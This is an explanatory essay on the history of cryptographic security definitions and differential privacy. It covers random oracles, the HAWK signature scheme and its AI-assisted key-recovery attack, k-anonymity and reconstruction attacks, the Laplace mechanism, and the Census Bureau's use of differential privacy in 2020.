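TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of SSL's successor, dropped the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher had attacked and permits only authenticated encryption for traffic. It appeared 28 years after Naor and Yung's paper. NIST moved faster when it sought encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Its 2016 call for proposals asked for general-purpose schemes that resist adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, even when the attacker obtains 2⁶⁴ decryptions. ML-KEM, the scheme NIST standardised in 2024, has this as its security goal.

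A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the holder of the matching secret key approved a message. The requirement for signatures is existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack, as John Mattsson quotes it in the discussion under NIST's *Announcement of the Onramp Round 2 Candidates* (2024). An adversary who can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses must still be unable to sign a new one.

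### Putting numbers in the proofs

Part of the delay was cultural. Rogaway studied under Micali and then went to IBM with Bellare, expecting to bring theory to engineers who lacked it. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) calls this idea "as naive as it was arrogant". The engineers were working on problems that theorists had never heard of. One came from Kerberos, a system that gives two computers on a network a shared key for a single session. Rogaway read every paper on Kerberos he could find, and none defined its goal. One of the papers was a play in which a developer keeps proposing protocols and a friend keeps breaking them, until the friend runs out of objections.

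Bellare and Rogaway defined a simpler version of the problem and proved a protocol secure. For years theorists found the problem uninteresting, and practitioners felt the same way about the proof. Their definitions also needed repairs. A later one, for distributing session keys, made the adversary stop as soon as it had been tested on a key. Rackoff found that a protocol could meet this definition and still leave some applications that used the keys unprotected. Researchers eventually used the framework to analyse Kerberos, SSH and TLS.

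Theorists also avoided block ciphers such as DES and AES, which scramble blocks of a fixed size under a key of a fixed size. If nothing can grow, terms like "polynomial time" and "negligible" mean nothing. Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway used explicit numbers instead. They studied CBC-MAC, a widely used method that produces a tag by running a message through a block cipher one block at a time. If an adversary sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, and each block has n bits, then

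chance of a forgery ≤ advantage against the block cipher + 2m²q²/2ⁿ.

For a billion messages (about 2³⁰) of one kilobyte each, AES has 128-bit blocks, so each message has 2⁶ blocks and the last term is 2 × 2⁷²/2¹²⁸, or 2⁻⁵⁵. DES has 64-bit blocks, so each message has 2⁷ blocks and the last term is 2¹¹. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for DES at this volume. An engineer can use this result to decide when to change keys, which a theorem about polynomials would not settle.

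### The dispute over what proofs are worth

The proofs for OAEP treat G and H as random oracles. A random oracle is an imaginary public box that gives a fresh random answer to each new question and the same answer to a repeated one. Real hash functions, by contrast, are short, fixed programs. Bellare and Rogaway promoted the method in 1993 because it gave simple, fast schemes some kind of proof.

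In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi built a scheme that is secure with a random oracle and insecure with any real hash function. Roughly, the scheme reveals its secret to anyone who submits a short program that predicts the hash function's answers. An attacker can submit the code of the real hash function itself, but no short program predicts a random oracle.

Goldreich wanted to abolish the random oracle model. He accepted it as a sanity check but thought people had come to mistake passing that check for real security. He compared the model to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made to cure snakebites and King Hezekiah destroyed after people began to worship it. Rogaway replied to this kind of criticism that every model leaves things out. The standard model ignores that real computers take time, use power and leak radiation, all of which can help an attacker. The counterexample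 is contrived, and designers have kept using random oracles in standards, including ML-KEM.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued more broadly in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2006) that the theorem-proof approach is often of limited relevance to cryptography. One of their examples was a signature scheme in which the signer hashes a message and applies the secret RSA operation to the result. The known proof turned any attacker who forges signatures into an algorithm for breaking RSA, but it was loose, meaning that the algorithm might be much slower than the attacker. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang had obtained a tight proof by having the signer hash one extra bit with the message. Koblitz and Menezes thought the extra bit could make no real difference, so the original scheme deserved the same confidence.

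Goldreich answered that nobody can know the bit is irrelevant when the only known tight proof depends on it. He thought intuition was especially unreliable in cryptography, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and looks for conditions the designer did not foresee. When schemes with proofs failed, he blamed inadequate definitions, such as the one that required only that the key stay hidden.

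He also answered the objection that a proof only replaces one assumption with another, arguing that some assumptions are much easier to judge than others. Nobody had an intuitive reason to believe that hard problems could have zero-knowledge proofs. But the existence of these proofs follows from the assumption that some processes are easy to carry out and hard to reverse, which many people find plausible.

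Goldreich is right that Koblitz and Menezes's only argument for ignoring the bit was their sense that it did not matter. But he was writing about research, and people who choose key sizes have to decide how much to rely on a loose proof. Many of them disregard the proof's numbers when following them would make a scheme slower or its keys larger, as HAWK's designers did.

### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme that ten cryptographers submitted in June 2023 to a NIST competition for signatures that can withstand quantum computers. The secret key is a matrix B, and the public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is a flipped copy of B. Q gives the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them, but not the columns themselves. In a toy version with whole numbers, if B's columns are (2, 1) and (1, 1), Q contains their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3. Finding B is easy at this size,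 but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, works in 1,024 dimensions. Recovering the key there is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem, the problem of matching two regular grids of points that have the same shape but different orientations.

*HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stronger definition than NIST required, in which the adversary also wins by producing a new signature on an old message. The paper proves that anyone who wins this game can also solve a problem called omSVP, in which the solver is given short vectors from the grid and has to find one more.

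This assumption was new, and it had already failed once. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry, computable from the public key, that turns any short vector into another. The designers changed the rules to exclude vectors produced this way, but the problem was still easy at the key sizes they had chosen. The vector (1, 0) stands for the first column of B, which is short by design, so a solver can submit (1, 0) without knowing the column. In the toy version, anyone can read the column's squared length, 5, from Q.

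Bos and colleagues acknowledged that this makes their reduction "vacuous". They could have fixed this with larger keys, but they knew of no way to forge a signature from such a vector, and small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions. They used the proof as evidence that the design was sound and set the key sizes by testing the best known attacks.

In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew another symmetry of the hidden grid could recover the key fast enough to halve the number of bits of security. They did not know how to find such a symmetry. NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026. A statement quoted in the discussion under NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) called HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" a primary challenge.

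By then the AI company Anthropic was close to an attack, and it shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found a usable symmetry in about 60 hours of work that cost about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The entries of B are polynomials, and replacing x with −x in all of them gives a second matrix, τ(B). In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis consider the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B). Computing V from this formula requires the secret key, but V is also one of the shortest vectors in another grid, which anyone can construct from Q. That grid has half as many dimensions as the original, which makes the search for V easier, and its regular shape makes the search easier still.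 Once the attacker has V, van Gent and Pulles's method recovers a working key.

| Version | Estimated cost of recovering a key before the attack | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a target, and recovered keys in a few hours on one server. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic announced the result. They explained on the HAWK website that simple fixes such as doubling the parameters would leave the scheme uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

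The definition of unforgeability was still sound, because it counts key recovery as a break, and someone who recovers the key can sign anything. Nobody found an error in the reduction either, but it could not have revealed the weakness because it relied on a problem that was already easy at these key sizes. The mistake was in the estimate of how hard it is to recover B from Q. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, similarly attributes the failure to HAWK's specific design and not to the underlying mathematics. The attack still takes exponential time, so it lowers the concrete security estimates but does not refute an assumption stated only in terms of polynomials.

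HAWK also failed to meet a separate definition, a set of extra requirements called BUFF that cover attackers who register public keys of their own making. Its designers had claimed that it met them. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted the claim for HAWK as specified, because its verification program barely checks whether a public key is valid.

Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the attack used only well-known tools, but applied them more thoroughly than before. He thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key encryption and signatures, even old ones like RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. If he is right, AI systems will test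 hardness assumptions much more severely than people have.

The HAWK result was easy to confirm, because anyone can run the program on a new public key and see whether the key it returns can sign messages. The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, but that attack takes far too many steps to run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking it on paper.

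## 1977 to 2006: from anonymised records to differential privacy

Encryption is meant to let one person read a message while everyone else learns nothing, whereas a statistical agency wants everyone to learn about the population from its tables, but not about any particular person in it.

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius tried to define what such a table should avoid. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprints his definition almost word for word. Under this definition, a release of statistics discloses something about a person if it lets anyone determine a fact about that person more accurately than they could without it. An agency that avoided all disclosure would teach its readers nothing new about any individual. In 1982, semantic security set much the same standard for ciphertexts.

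The definition is very broad. If a table shows that all 30 recipients of a benefit in a county are Black, it discloses the race of every recipient. Dalenius even included facts about people outside the survey. The committee, which included Dalenius, adopted his definition but did not want agencies to avoid every disclosure, because that would end a large proportion of their publications. The statute governing the Census Bureau bans any publication from which a reader could identify a particular person's data, and the committee thought that reading such laws literally would stop or drastically reduce federal statistics. Agencies still had no clear rule for how much disclosure to allow.

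### k-anonymity and its repairs

Many organisations anonymised records just by deleting names, addresses and other obvious identifiers. The agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers such records for about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold a copy to industry. The records still contained each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002) describes in *k-Anonymity* how she bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date and three of them were men. Of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. This was strong evidence that the matching medical records were his, though a man who wasn't registered to vote could have had the same details.

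Sweeney used 1990 census figures to estimate that five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex were probably enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), a critical re-examination of the case, stresses that privacy rules also have to preserve the accuracy of research that uses medical records.

Sweeney's remedy was to hide each person in a group. A quasi-identifier is a set of attributes, such as ZIP code, birth date and sex, that someone could match against other data. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Publishers usually achieve this by making the values vaguer, such as by giving an age range instead of an age.

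Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, give the example of a hospital with twelve patients. Its table is 4-anonymous:

| ZIP code | Age | Diagnoses of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130\*\* | Under 30 | Heart disease, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 1485\* | 40 or over | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 130\*\* | 30 to 39 | Cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |

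Alice knows that her neighbour Bob is in the hospital, that he is 31 and that his ZIP code is 13053. His record must be in the last group, where every patient has cancer, so she can tell that he has cancer without knowing which row is his.

Such groups need not be rare. Suppose a table has 60,000 rows in groups of five, and three diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to age or address. All five members of a group have the same diagnosis with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. Roughly 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal the diagnoses of about 740 people.

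Outside knowledge can also expose a patient's diagnosis. Another patient, Umeko, is 21 and lives in ZIP code 13068, so she has either heart disease or a viral infection. A reader who knows that she is Japanese, and that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, can be almost certain that she has an infection.

In 2006 Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity, which also requires the sensitive values in each group to vary. In its simplest form, each group must contain at least ℓ different diagnoses, so a reader must rule out at least ℓ − 1 of them to be sure of a person's diagnosis.

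Ninghui Li, Tiancheng Li and Suresh Venkatasubramanian described attacks on this condition in 2007. A group whose members have stomach ulcers, gastritis or stomach cancer contains three different diagnoses, but a reader still learns that everyone in it has a stomach disease. If 1 per cent of the people in a table have some infection, a group in which half have it is 2-diverse, but a reader's estimate of the chance that any given member has it rises from 1 to 50 per cent. They proposed another condition, t-closeness, which requires the mix of diagnoses in every group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. A small t prevents these attacks, but it also hides most of the connection between diagnosis and age or address, which is often what researchers want to study.

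Privacy researchers were revising their definitions after each attack, much as cipher designers had revised their ciphers before 1982. Sweeney had acknowledged that her method mainly guarded against known attacks, because a publisher cannot foresee every attack.

All three conditions also apply to one table at a time. Suppose a reader knows that Bob visited two hospitals for the same illness, and each hospital publishes a table. In the first, his group has asthma, cancer, diabetes and flu. In the second, it has cancer, hepatitis, migraine and pneumonia. Only cancer appears in both, so the reader learns that Bob has cancer. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith analysed attacks of this kind in 2008.

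### Reconstructing a database from its statistics

A data holder can also keep the records private and answer questions about them. Exact answers can reveal information about one person even when every count is large. For example, if 418 patients have an illness, and 417 patients other than Bob have it, then Bob has it. Adding random noise to the answers obscures such differences. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studied how much noise is needed.

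In their model, the database is a string of n bits, one for each person, with a 1 for everyone who has the illness. An analyst can name any set of people and ask how many 1s it contains. Each answer may be wrong by up to E.

Suppose the analyst asks about every possible set, then looks for a string c that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true database d fits. For any set of people, the counts from c and d are both within E of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2E. For the set of people who have a 1 in d and a 0 in c, the two counts differ by the size of the set, so it contains at most 2E people. By the same argument, at most 2E people have a 0 in d and a 1 in c. The string c is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. If n is 1,000 and every answer is accurate to within 10, the analyst gets at least 960 bits right.

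Nobody could ask all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack. The analyst asks about random sets of people, using somewhat more sets than there are people in the database, and treats each unknown bit as a number between 0 and 1. Each answer limits the sum of the numbers in its set. Linear programming, a standard technique, quickly finds numbers that fit all the limits, and the analyst rounds each one to 0 or 1. This recovers nearly the whole database if the errors are well below √n, which is 1,000 for a database of a million people.

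A data holder who answers that many questions must therefore make errors of about √n or reveal the data. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016, the journal version of a 2006 paper) cites earlier proofs that the noise can be smaller than ordinary sampling error if analysts ask far fewer questions than there are people in the data. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, the discovery of these attacks led directly to differential privacy.

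### Why useful statistics cannot meet Dalenius's goal

Noise can prevent reconstruction, but it cannot achieve Dalenius's goal while the answers remain useful. Cynthia Dwork, one of the designers of non-malleable encryption, proved this in 2006. *Differential Privacy* illustrates her result with an example. Suppose that the radio presenter Terry Gross considers her exact height private, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows relatively little about her height, but can use the database to work it out exactly, even if the database does not include her.

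The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, uses the published statistics as a one-time pad. Suppose a table answers four yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, and the answers are 1001. Bob's diagnosis has the code 1100. Someone who knows both the answers and the diagnosis gives the adversary 1100 ⊕ 1001 = 0101. This string alone reveals nothing about the diagnosis, but an adversary who also has the table can compute 0101 ⊕ 1001 = 1100. If the statistics are noisy or only partly unpredictable, the proof first extracts a shorter, almost random string from them, which anyone with a roughly correct copy of the statistics can reproduce.

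Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, admit that this adversary is "arguably contrived". They conclude that the obstacle is the usefulness of statistics, which are useful when they tell readers something they could not have predicted. Any such information can turn a harmless fact into a harmful one. Encryption avoids the problem because a ciphertext is supposed to be useless to an eavesdropper. With statistics, the intended reader and the adversary are the same person, so a key cannot give access to one and not the other. The 1978 committee had rejected zero disclosure because it would end too many publications, and Dwork's theorem implies that it would end essentially all the useful ones.

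### With and without one person's data

An attacker could learn Terry Gross's height whether or not she was in the database, so leaving her data out would not have helped her. Dwork and her colleagues therefore chose to limit how much a person's own data can change the output of an analysis, rather than what anyone can learn about that person.

Call two databases neighbours if they are identical except that one contains one additional person. A mechanism M is a randomised procedure that takes a database and produces an output to publish. It is ε-differentially private if

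Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for all neighbours D and D′, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs.

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the output before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, and would have a 5 per cent chance of refusing her if her data were absent from the database. If her data are included, the chance is between about 4.5 and 5.5 per cent.

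The 2006 conference paper called this property ε-indistinguishability, and Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy". In that paper, neighbouring datasets had the same number of people and differed in one person's data. Changing someone's data amounts to removing one record and adding another, so an algorithm that satisfies the newer definition with ε satisfies the older one with at most 2ε.

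Like the indistinguishability of encryptions, differential privacy limits how well an adversary can tell two situations apart. It holds even if the adversary has unlimited computing power and any amount of outside knowledge. But ε cannot be negligible. Removing one person from a database changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all n people changes it by a factor of at most e^(nε). If ε were much smaller than 1/n, the output would be almost the same for every database of that size, and so useless.

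Because ε has to be fairly large, the definition limits the ratio between two probabilities and not the difference between them. If a mechanism publishes each person's full record with probability 1/1,000, one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001. A small limit on the difference would therefore allow this mechanism, even though it exposes about a thousand people in a database of a million. The mechanism is not differentially private for any ε, because an output that contains Alice's record could not occur without her data.

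Dwork and colleagues also connected their definition to older definitions from cryptography. In one version, a simulator that never receives a person's data must imitate the real output to within a factor of e^ε. In another, the adversary already knows everyone else's data, and seeing the output may change the probability of any fact about the remaining person by at most a factor of e^ε. Both are equivalent to differential privacy, apart from a factor of up to two in ε.

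### Randomised response

Survey researchers already had a differentially private method, randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for asking about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

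Someone who has cheated says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says yes with probability 1/4. For "no" the two probabilities are reversed. Changing a person's true answer therefore changes the probability of either reply by a factor of three, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

If 300 of the 1,000 people have cheated, the researcher can expect about

300 × 3/4 + 700 × 1/4 = 225 + 175 = 400

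yes answers. To work backwards, let T be the unknown number of cheats. The expected number of yes answers is 3T/4 + (1,000 − T)/4 = 250 + T/2. Setting this equal to 400 gives T = 300.

A single answer reveals much less. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob has cheated, hearing him say yes raises it to (0.1 × 3/4) ÷ (0.1 × 3/4 + 0.9 × 1/4), or 25 per cent. Bob does not have to trust the researcher, who never learns how Bob's coin tosses landed. But 1,000 people's coin tosses add a lot of noise, giving the estimate of 300 a standard deviation of about 27.

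### The Laplace mechanism

If people trust a data holder with their true answers, it can add noise just once, to the total. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has to make a count of 300 hard to distinguish from a count of 301. This means that the probability density of the noise must not change by more than a factor of e^ε between points one unit apart. To keep large errors rare, it should also fall quickly on both sides of zero. The curve e^(−ε|y|), where y is the amount of noise, falls by exactly a factor of e^ε per unit. The area under it is 2/ε, and a probability density must have an area of 1, so dividing by 2/ε gives

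h(y) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|).

This is the Laplace distribution. To check the guarantee, let c and c′ be the true counts in two neighbouring databases. The densities of a published answer t are h(t − c) and h(t − c′), and their ratio is

h(t − c) ÷ h(t − c′) = e^(ε(|t − c′| − |t − c|)) ≤ e^(ε|c − c′|) ≤ e^ε.

The first inequality holds because the distances from t to c and from t to c′ differ by at most the distance between c and c′. The second holds because the counts differ by at most 1. Since the bound holds at every t, it also holds for the total probability of any set of answers.

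The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the database. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 and exceeds 30 in either direction only 5 per cent of the time. Noise of that size would swamp a count of 10 but hardly matter for a count of 100,000. With ε = ln 3, the standard deviation is about 1.3, compared with 27 for randomised response at the same ε.

For other questions, the noise has to be proportional to the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the answer. A total of incomes capped at 100,000 dollars needs 100,000 times as much noise as a count. But a table that counts people by age and county needs only as much noise in each cell as a single count, because each person falls into one cell and so adding someone changes the whole table by 1. Nissim and Adam Smith noticed this first, and Dwork calls the example pivotal in convincing her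 that the approach was viable.

### Later processing and composition

A reader may combine a published output with newspapers, voter lists or anything else. Suppose the reader applies a function g to the output of M. For any set S of results, let T be the set of outputs that g turns into members of S. Then g(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in T, so

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S].

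If g is randomised, the inequality holds for each outcome of its random choices, and therefore on average. Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original records.

Repeated questions do weaken it, since an analyst who asks the same thing many times can average out the noise. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are differentially private with ε₁ and ε₂, and use separate randomness. The probability that they produce outputs a and b is

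Pr[M₁(D) = a] × Pr[M₂(D) = b] ≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂) × Pr[M₁(D′) = a] × Pr[M₂(D′) = b],

because each factor on the left is at most e^ε₁ or e^ε₂ times the matching factor on the right. Together, the two mechanisms are differentially private with ε₁ + ε₂. This remains true if the analyst chooses M₂ after seeing a, since the bound holds for any mechanism with ε₂.

A data holder can therefore set a budget for ε and stop answering when analysts have used it up. A budget of 1 allows ten counts at 0.1 each. The rule also holds when organisations do not coordinate. If two hospitals each publish statistics with ε = 0.1, a patient at both has a guarantee of ε = 0.2. The original definition of zero knowledge did not guarantee that a protocol would remain zero-knowledge even when run twice.

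The guarantee weakens, however, with each further analysis of the same data. A hundred analyses at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a bound that rules out very little. A data holder who wants to answer k questions within a fixed total ε can allow only ε/k for each, so the noise in every answer grows in proportion to k. The most widely used variant of the definition adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which makes the total ε grow more slowly over many analyses.

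### What differential privacy does not promise

Suppose a study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease, and an insurer who knows that Alice smokes then raises her premium. Differential privacy does not prevent this, even if Alice took part in the study, because the insurer would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without her data. Dalenius would have counted the insurer's conclusion as a disclosure, but a rule against such conclusions would also rule out the study, whose purpose was to learn how smoking affects people.

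The definition protects groups less well than individuals. If an infection spreads through a household of five, the other four records reveal a lot about the fifth person. Removing all five can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(5ε), so a small ε still protects the household, but a larger one may not.

The definition also does not determine how small ε should be. Dwork and colleagues describe ε as a parameter "chosen by policy", so companies and the US Census Bureau later had to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

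## 2008 to 2026: differential privacy in companies and the US census

The US Census Bureau became the first organisation to publish data under differential privacy in 2008, when it adopted the definition for OnTheMap, an online map that shows where the people who work in an area live. Some journeys to work have only one commuter, so exact counts could reveal where that person lives. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and Daniel Kifer, who had helped to devise ℓ-diversity, designed the protection with the economist John Abowd and two others. Their program models the real commuting patterns, adds noise, and generates artificial commuters for the map. Under the strict definition, many of these artificial commuters would have travelled implausibly far to work, so the team used a weaker version that may fail with a small probability.

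### Browsers and phones

Google wanted to know which home pages people had set in its Chrome browser, because malicious software often changes that setting. In 2014 Úlfar Erlingsson, Vasyl Pihur and Aleksandra Korolova described RAPPOR, a system that collects such data by randomised response. The browser converts the home page's address into a string of bits, nearly all 0. If each address sets two bits to 1, and the browser then randomises every bit with the coin tosses from Warner's tax survey, ε is ln 3 per bit. Changing the home page then alters at most four bits, two switching off and two switching on, so ε for the whole string is 4 ln 3, or about 4.4.

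If the browser randomized the user's home page anew for every report, Google could average out the noise over a few months. RAPPOR therefore stores the first noisy string and reuses it for as long as the home page stays the same. It also adds fresh noise to each report, because the stored string could otherwise be used to track the user.

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy to learn which words and emojis people typed, but it did not publish ε. Jun Tang, Korolova and three colleagues determined the values in 2017 by examining the code on Apple's computers. Each item sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, but a day's items could add up to 16. This limit reset daily, so by the composition rule the total could reach 480 after a month. Even a single day's ε of 16 allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁶, or about nine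 million. Apple disputed the calculation because it added ε across different kinds of data, and later that year published values between 2 and 8 per report for several features.

Both sides could call the system differentially private because they were calculating ε for different units. Each ε limits what Apple can learn from the unit it covers, whether that is one report, one day or one lifetime. In March 2025 NIST published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy. It advises readers to check what unit the guarantee protects as well as the size of ε, but it does not set a value of ε that everyone must meet.

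Theorists had accepted the definition well before then. In 2017 Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for their 2006 paper.

### Reconstructing the 2010 census

From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected census data mainly by swapping, which meant exchanging some households' records with those of similar households in other places before compiling the tables. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret. After the 2010 census, its researchers used the kind of attack that Dinur and Nissim had described in 2003 to test whether swapping still worked.

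Published tables can reveal the individual records behind them. For example, suppose three people live on a block. One table lists a man in his early thirties and two women aged 60 or 61. Another lists one White person in the younger age group, and one White person and one Asian person in the older group. The residents must be a White man, a White woman and an Asian woman. If a table for the wider area shows that no woman there is 60, both women are 61.

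The Bureau's team turned about 6.2 billion published figures into equations and used a computer to find records that satisfied them. This produced 308,745,538 records, one for every person counted in 2010, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Of these, 46 per cent matched a confidential record exactly, and 71 per cent matched if the age could be off by a year.

These records had no names. To add names, the team looked in other databases for people with the same block, sex and approximate age, then used the confidential census file to check whether the name, race and ethnicity belonged to the same person.

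| Attacker's source of names | People the attacker would name | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases from around 2010 | 138 million | 52 million (17% of the population) |
| Data as accurate as the census's own | 238 million | 179 million (58%) |

The law forbids the Bureau to publish identifiable data, so it compared ways to stop the attack and chose differential privacy for the 2020 census. The privacy blogger Ted stresses in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose it because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that blocked the attack, not because the mathematics was appealing.

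### Were the matches luck?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected in 2021 that the experiment had no control group. People's ages and sexes are easy to match by chance. If 150 combinations of age and sex were equally common, a random guess would match somebody on a block of 100 people about 49 per cent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated the experiment with random ages and sexes, and assigned everyone on a block that block's most common race and ethnicity. About 41 per cent of these invented people matched a real one, not far below the Bureau's 46 per cent. They concluded that the experiment had not shown a credible threat.

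This was a serious criticism of the headline figure, and the Bureau replied that an average over the whole population hides the people most at risk. Guessing the most common race on the block works well for most residents but is always wrong for anyone of a different race. In a 2023 paper, Abowd and colleagues looked at those people separately. They also identified the blocks where the equations had only one solution, which an attacker can do with public tables alone. These made up 70 per cent of blocks, with 97 million residents, and an attacker would know that the reconstruction of those blocks matched the file behind the tables. For 3.4 million of those residents, who were unique in their block by age and sex and did not belong to its largest racial or ethnic group, an attacker could attach names with 95 per cent accuracy.

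Swapping had altered some records in that file, so even a perfect reconstruction could be wrong about a particular household. But luck cannot explain an accuracy of 95 per cent, which leaves little doubt that swapping protected these people badly. Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the first published results, but their criticism does not hold for the later analysis.

### Noise in the 2020 count

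The Bureau's new system adds noise to tables at every geographic level from the nation down to the block, but leaves each state's total population exact. The noise makes some counts negative or inconsistent, so the system then adjusts the counts to whole numbers that add up.

These adjustments cause a bias that the noise alone does not. Suppose the true count of some group on a block is 0, and the noise is equally likely to be +3 or −3. The system can publish 3 but has to change −3 to 0, so the published count averages 1.5. To keep the totals right, it has to subtract those extra people from places or groups with larger counts.

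Christopher Kenny and other political scientists and statisticians at Harvard tested how the system affected voting districts, using demonstration files in which the Bureau had applied it to 2010 data. The files undercounted people in racially or politically mixed precincts. Courts expect congressional districts to have almost exactly equal populations, and the team thought that maps drawn from such data would probably violate that standard. The team could still predict people's race accurately from their names and addresses, which made the added errors look pointless.

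The Bureau pointed out that no census is accurate to the last person, and that swapping had already altered the earlier data the critics used as a benchmark. It also changed the system, raising ε from 4.5 in an early demonstration file to 12.2 by April 2021. In June the Bureau's policy committee settled on 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for housing. The Bureau tuned the system so that, in areas of at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial group would nearly always be accurate to within five percentage points.

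The finding about race is a weaker objection than it seems, because surnames and neighbourhoods predict race through patterns in the population. They would predict a person's race even if that person had never filled in a form. Differential privacy permits this kind of inference for the same reason it permits the study of smoking.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the new system, arguing that the Bureau would give states deliberately false numbers. A three-judge court refused to block it that June, and Alabama later dropped the case. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* describes a second legal challenge. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force new 2020 census results. A court ruled that the group had missed the deadline, and its refiled case challenges a different statistical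 technique.

### What ε = 17 guarantees

Critics could fairly ask whether an ε of 17.14 still counted as privacy. It allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 28 million. An adversary who starts out giving a claim about Alice a one-in-a-million chance of being true could end up 96 per cent sure of it.

The defenders answer that the figure is the worst case for all the tables together, and that most secrets are better protected. For example, if Alice moved to another block in the same tract, the tables for the nation, her state, her county and her tract would stay the same. So only the part of the budget that the Bureau assigned to smaller areas counts toward the limit on what readers can learn about which block she lives on. Kifer, Abowd and others worked out guarantees of this kind in 2022. The budget also remains an upper limit when attackers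 bring new data or invent new methods, a guarantee that swapping did not provide.

Still, a theorem that permits a factor of 28 million cannot have convinced the Bureau that the 2020 data were safe. Ted writes that the Bureau chose the parameters to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of privacy. HAWK's designers likewise did not rely on their proof to set key sizes.

Nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose ε. In 2019 Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan reported interviews with people who had deployed differential privacy and found very little agreement on how to choose it. They proposed a public register of the ε values in use. Abowd and Ian Schmutte argued the same year that accuracy and privacy are both public goods, and that an agency should increase accuracy only as long as the public values the gain more than the privacy lost. The principle is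 reasonable, but applying it requires measuring how much people value each, and surveys can do this only roughly.

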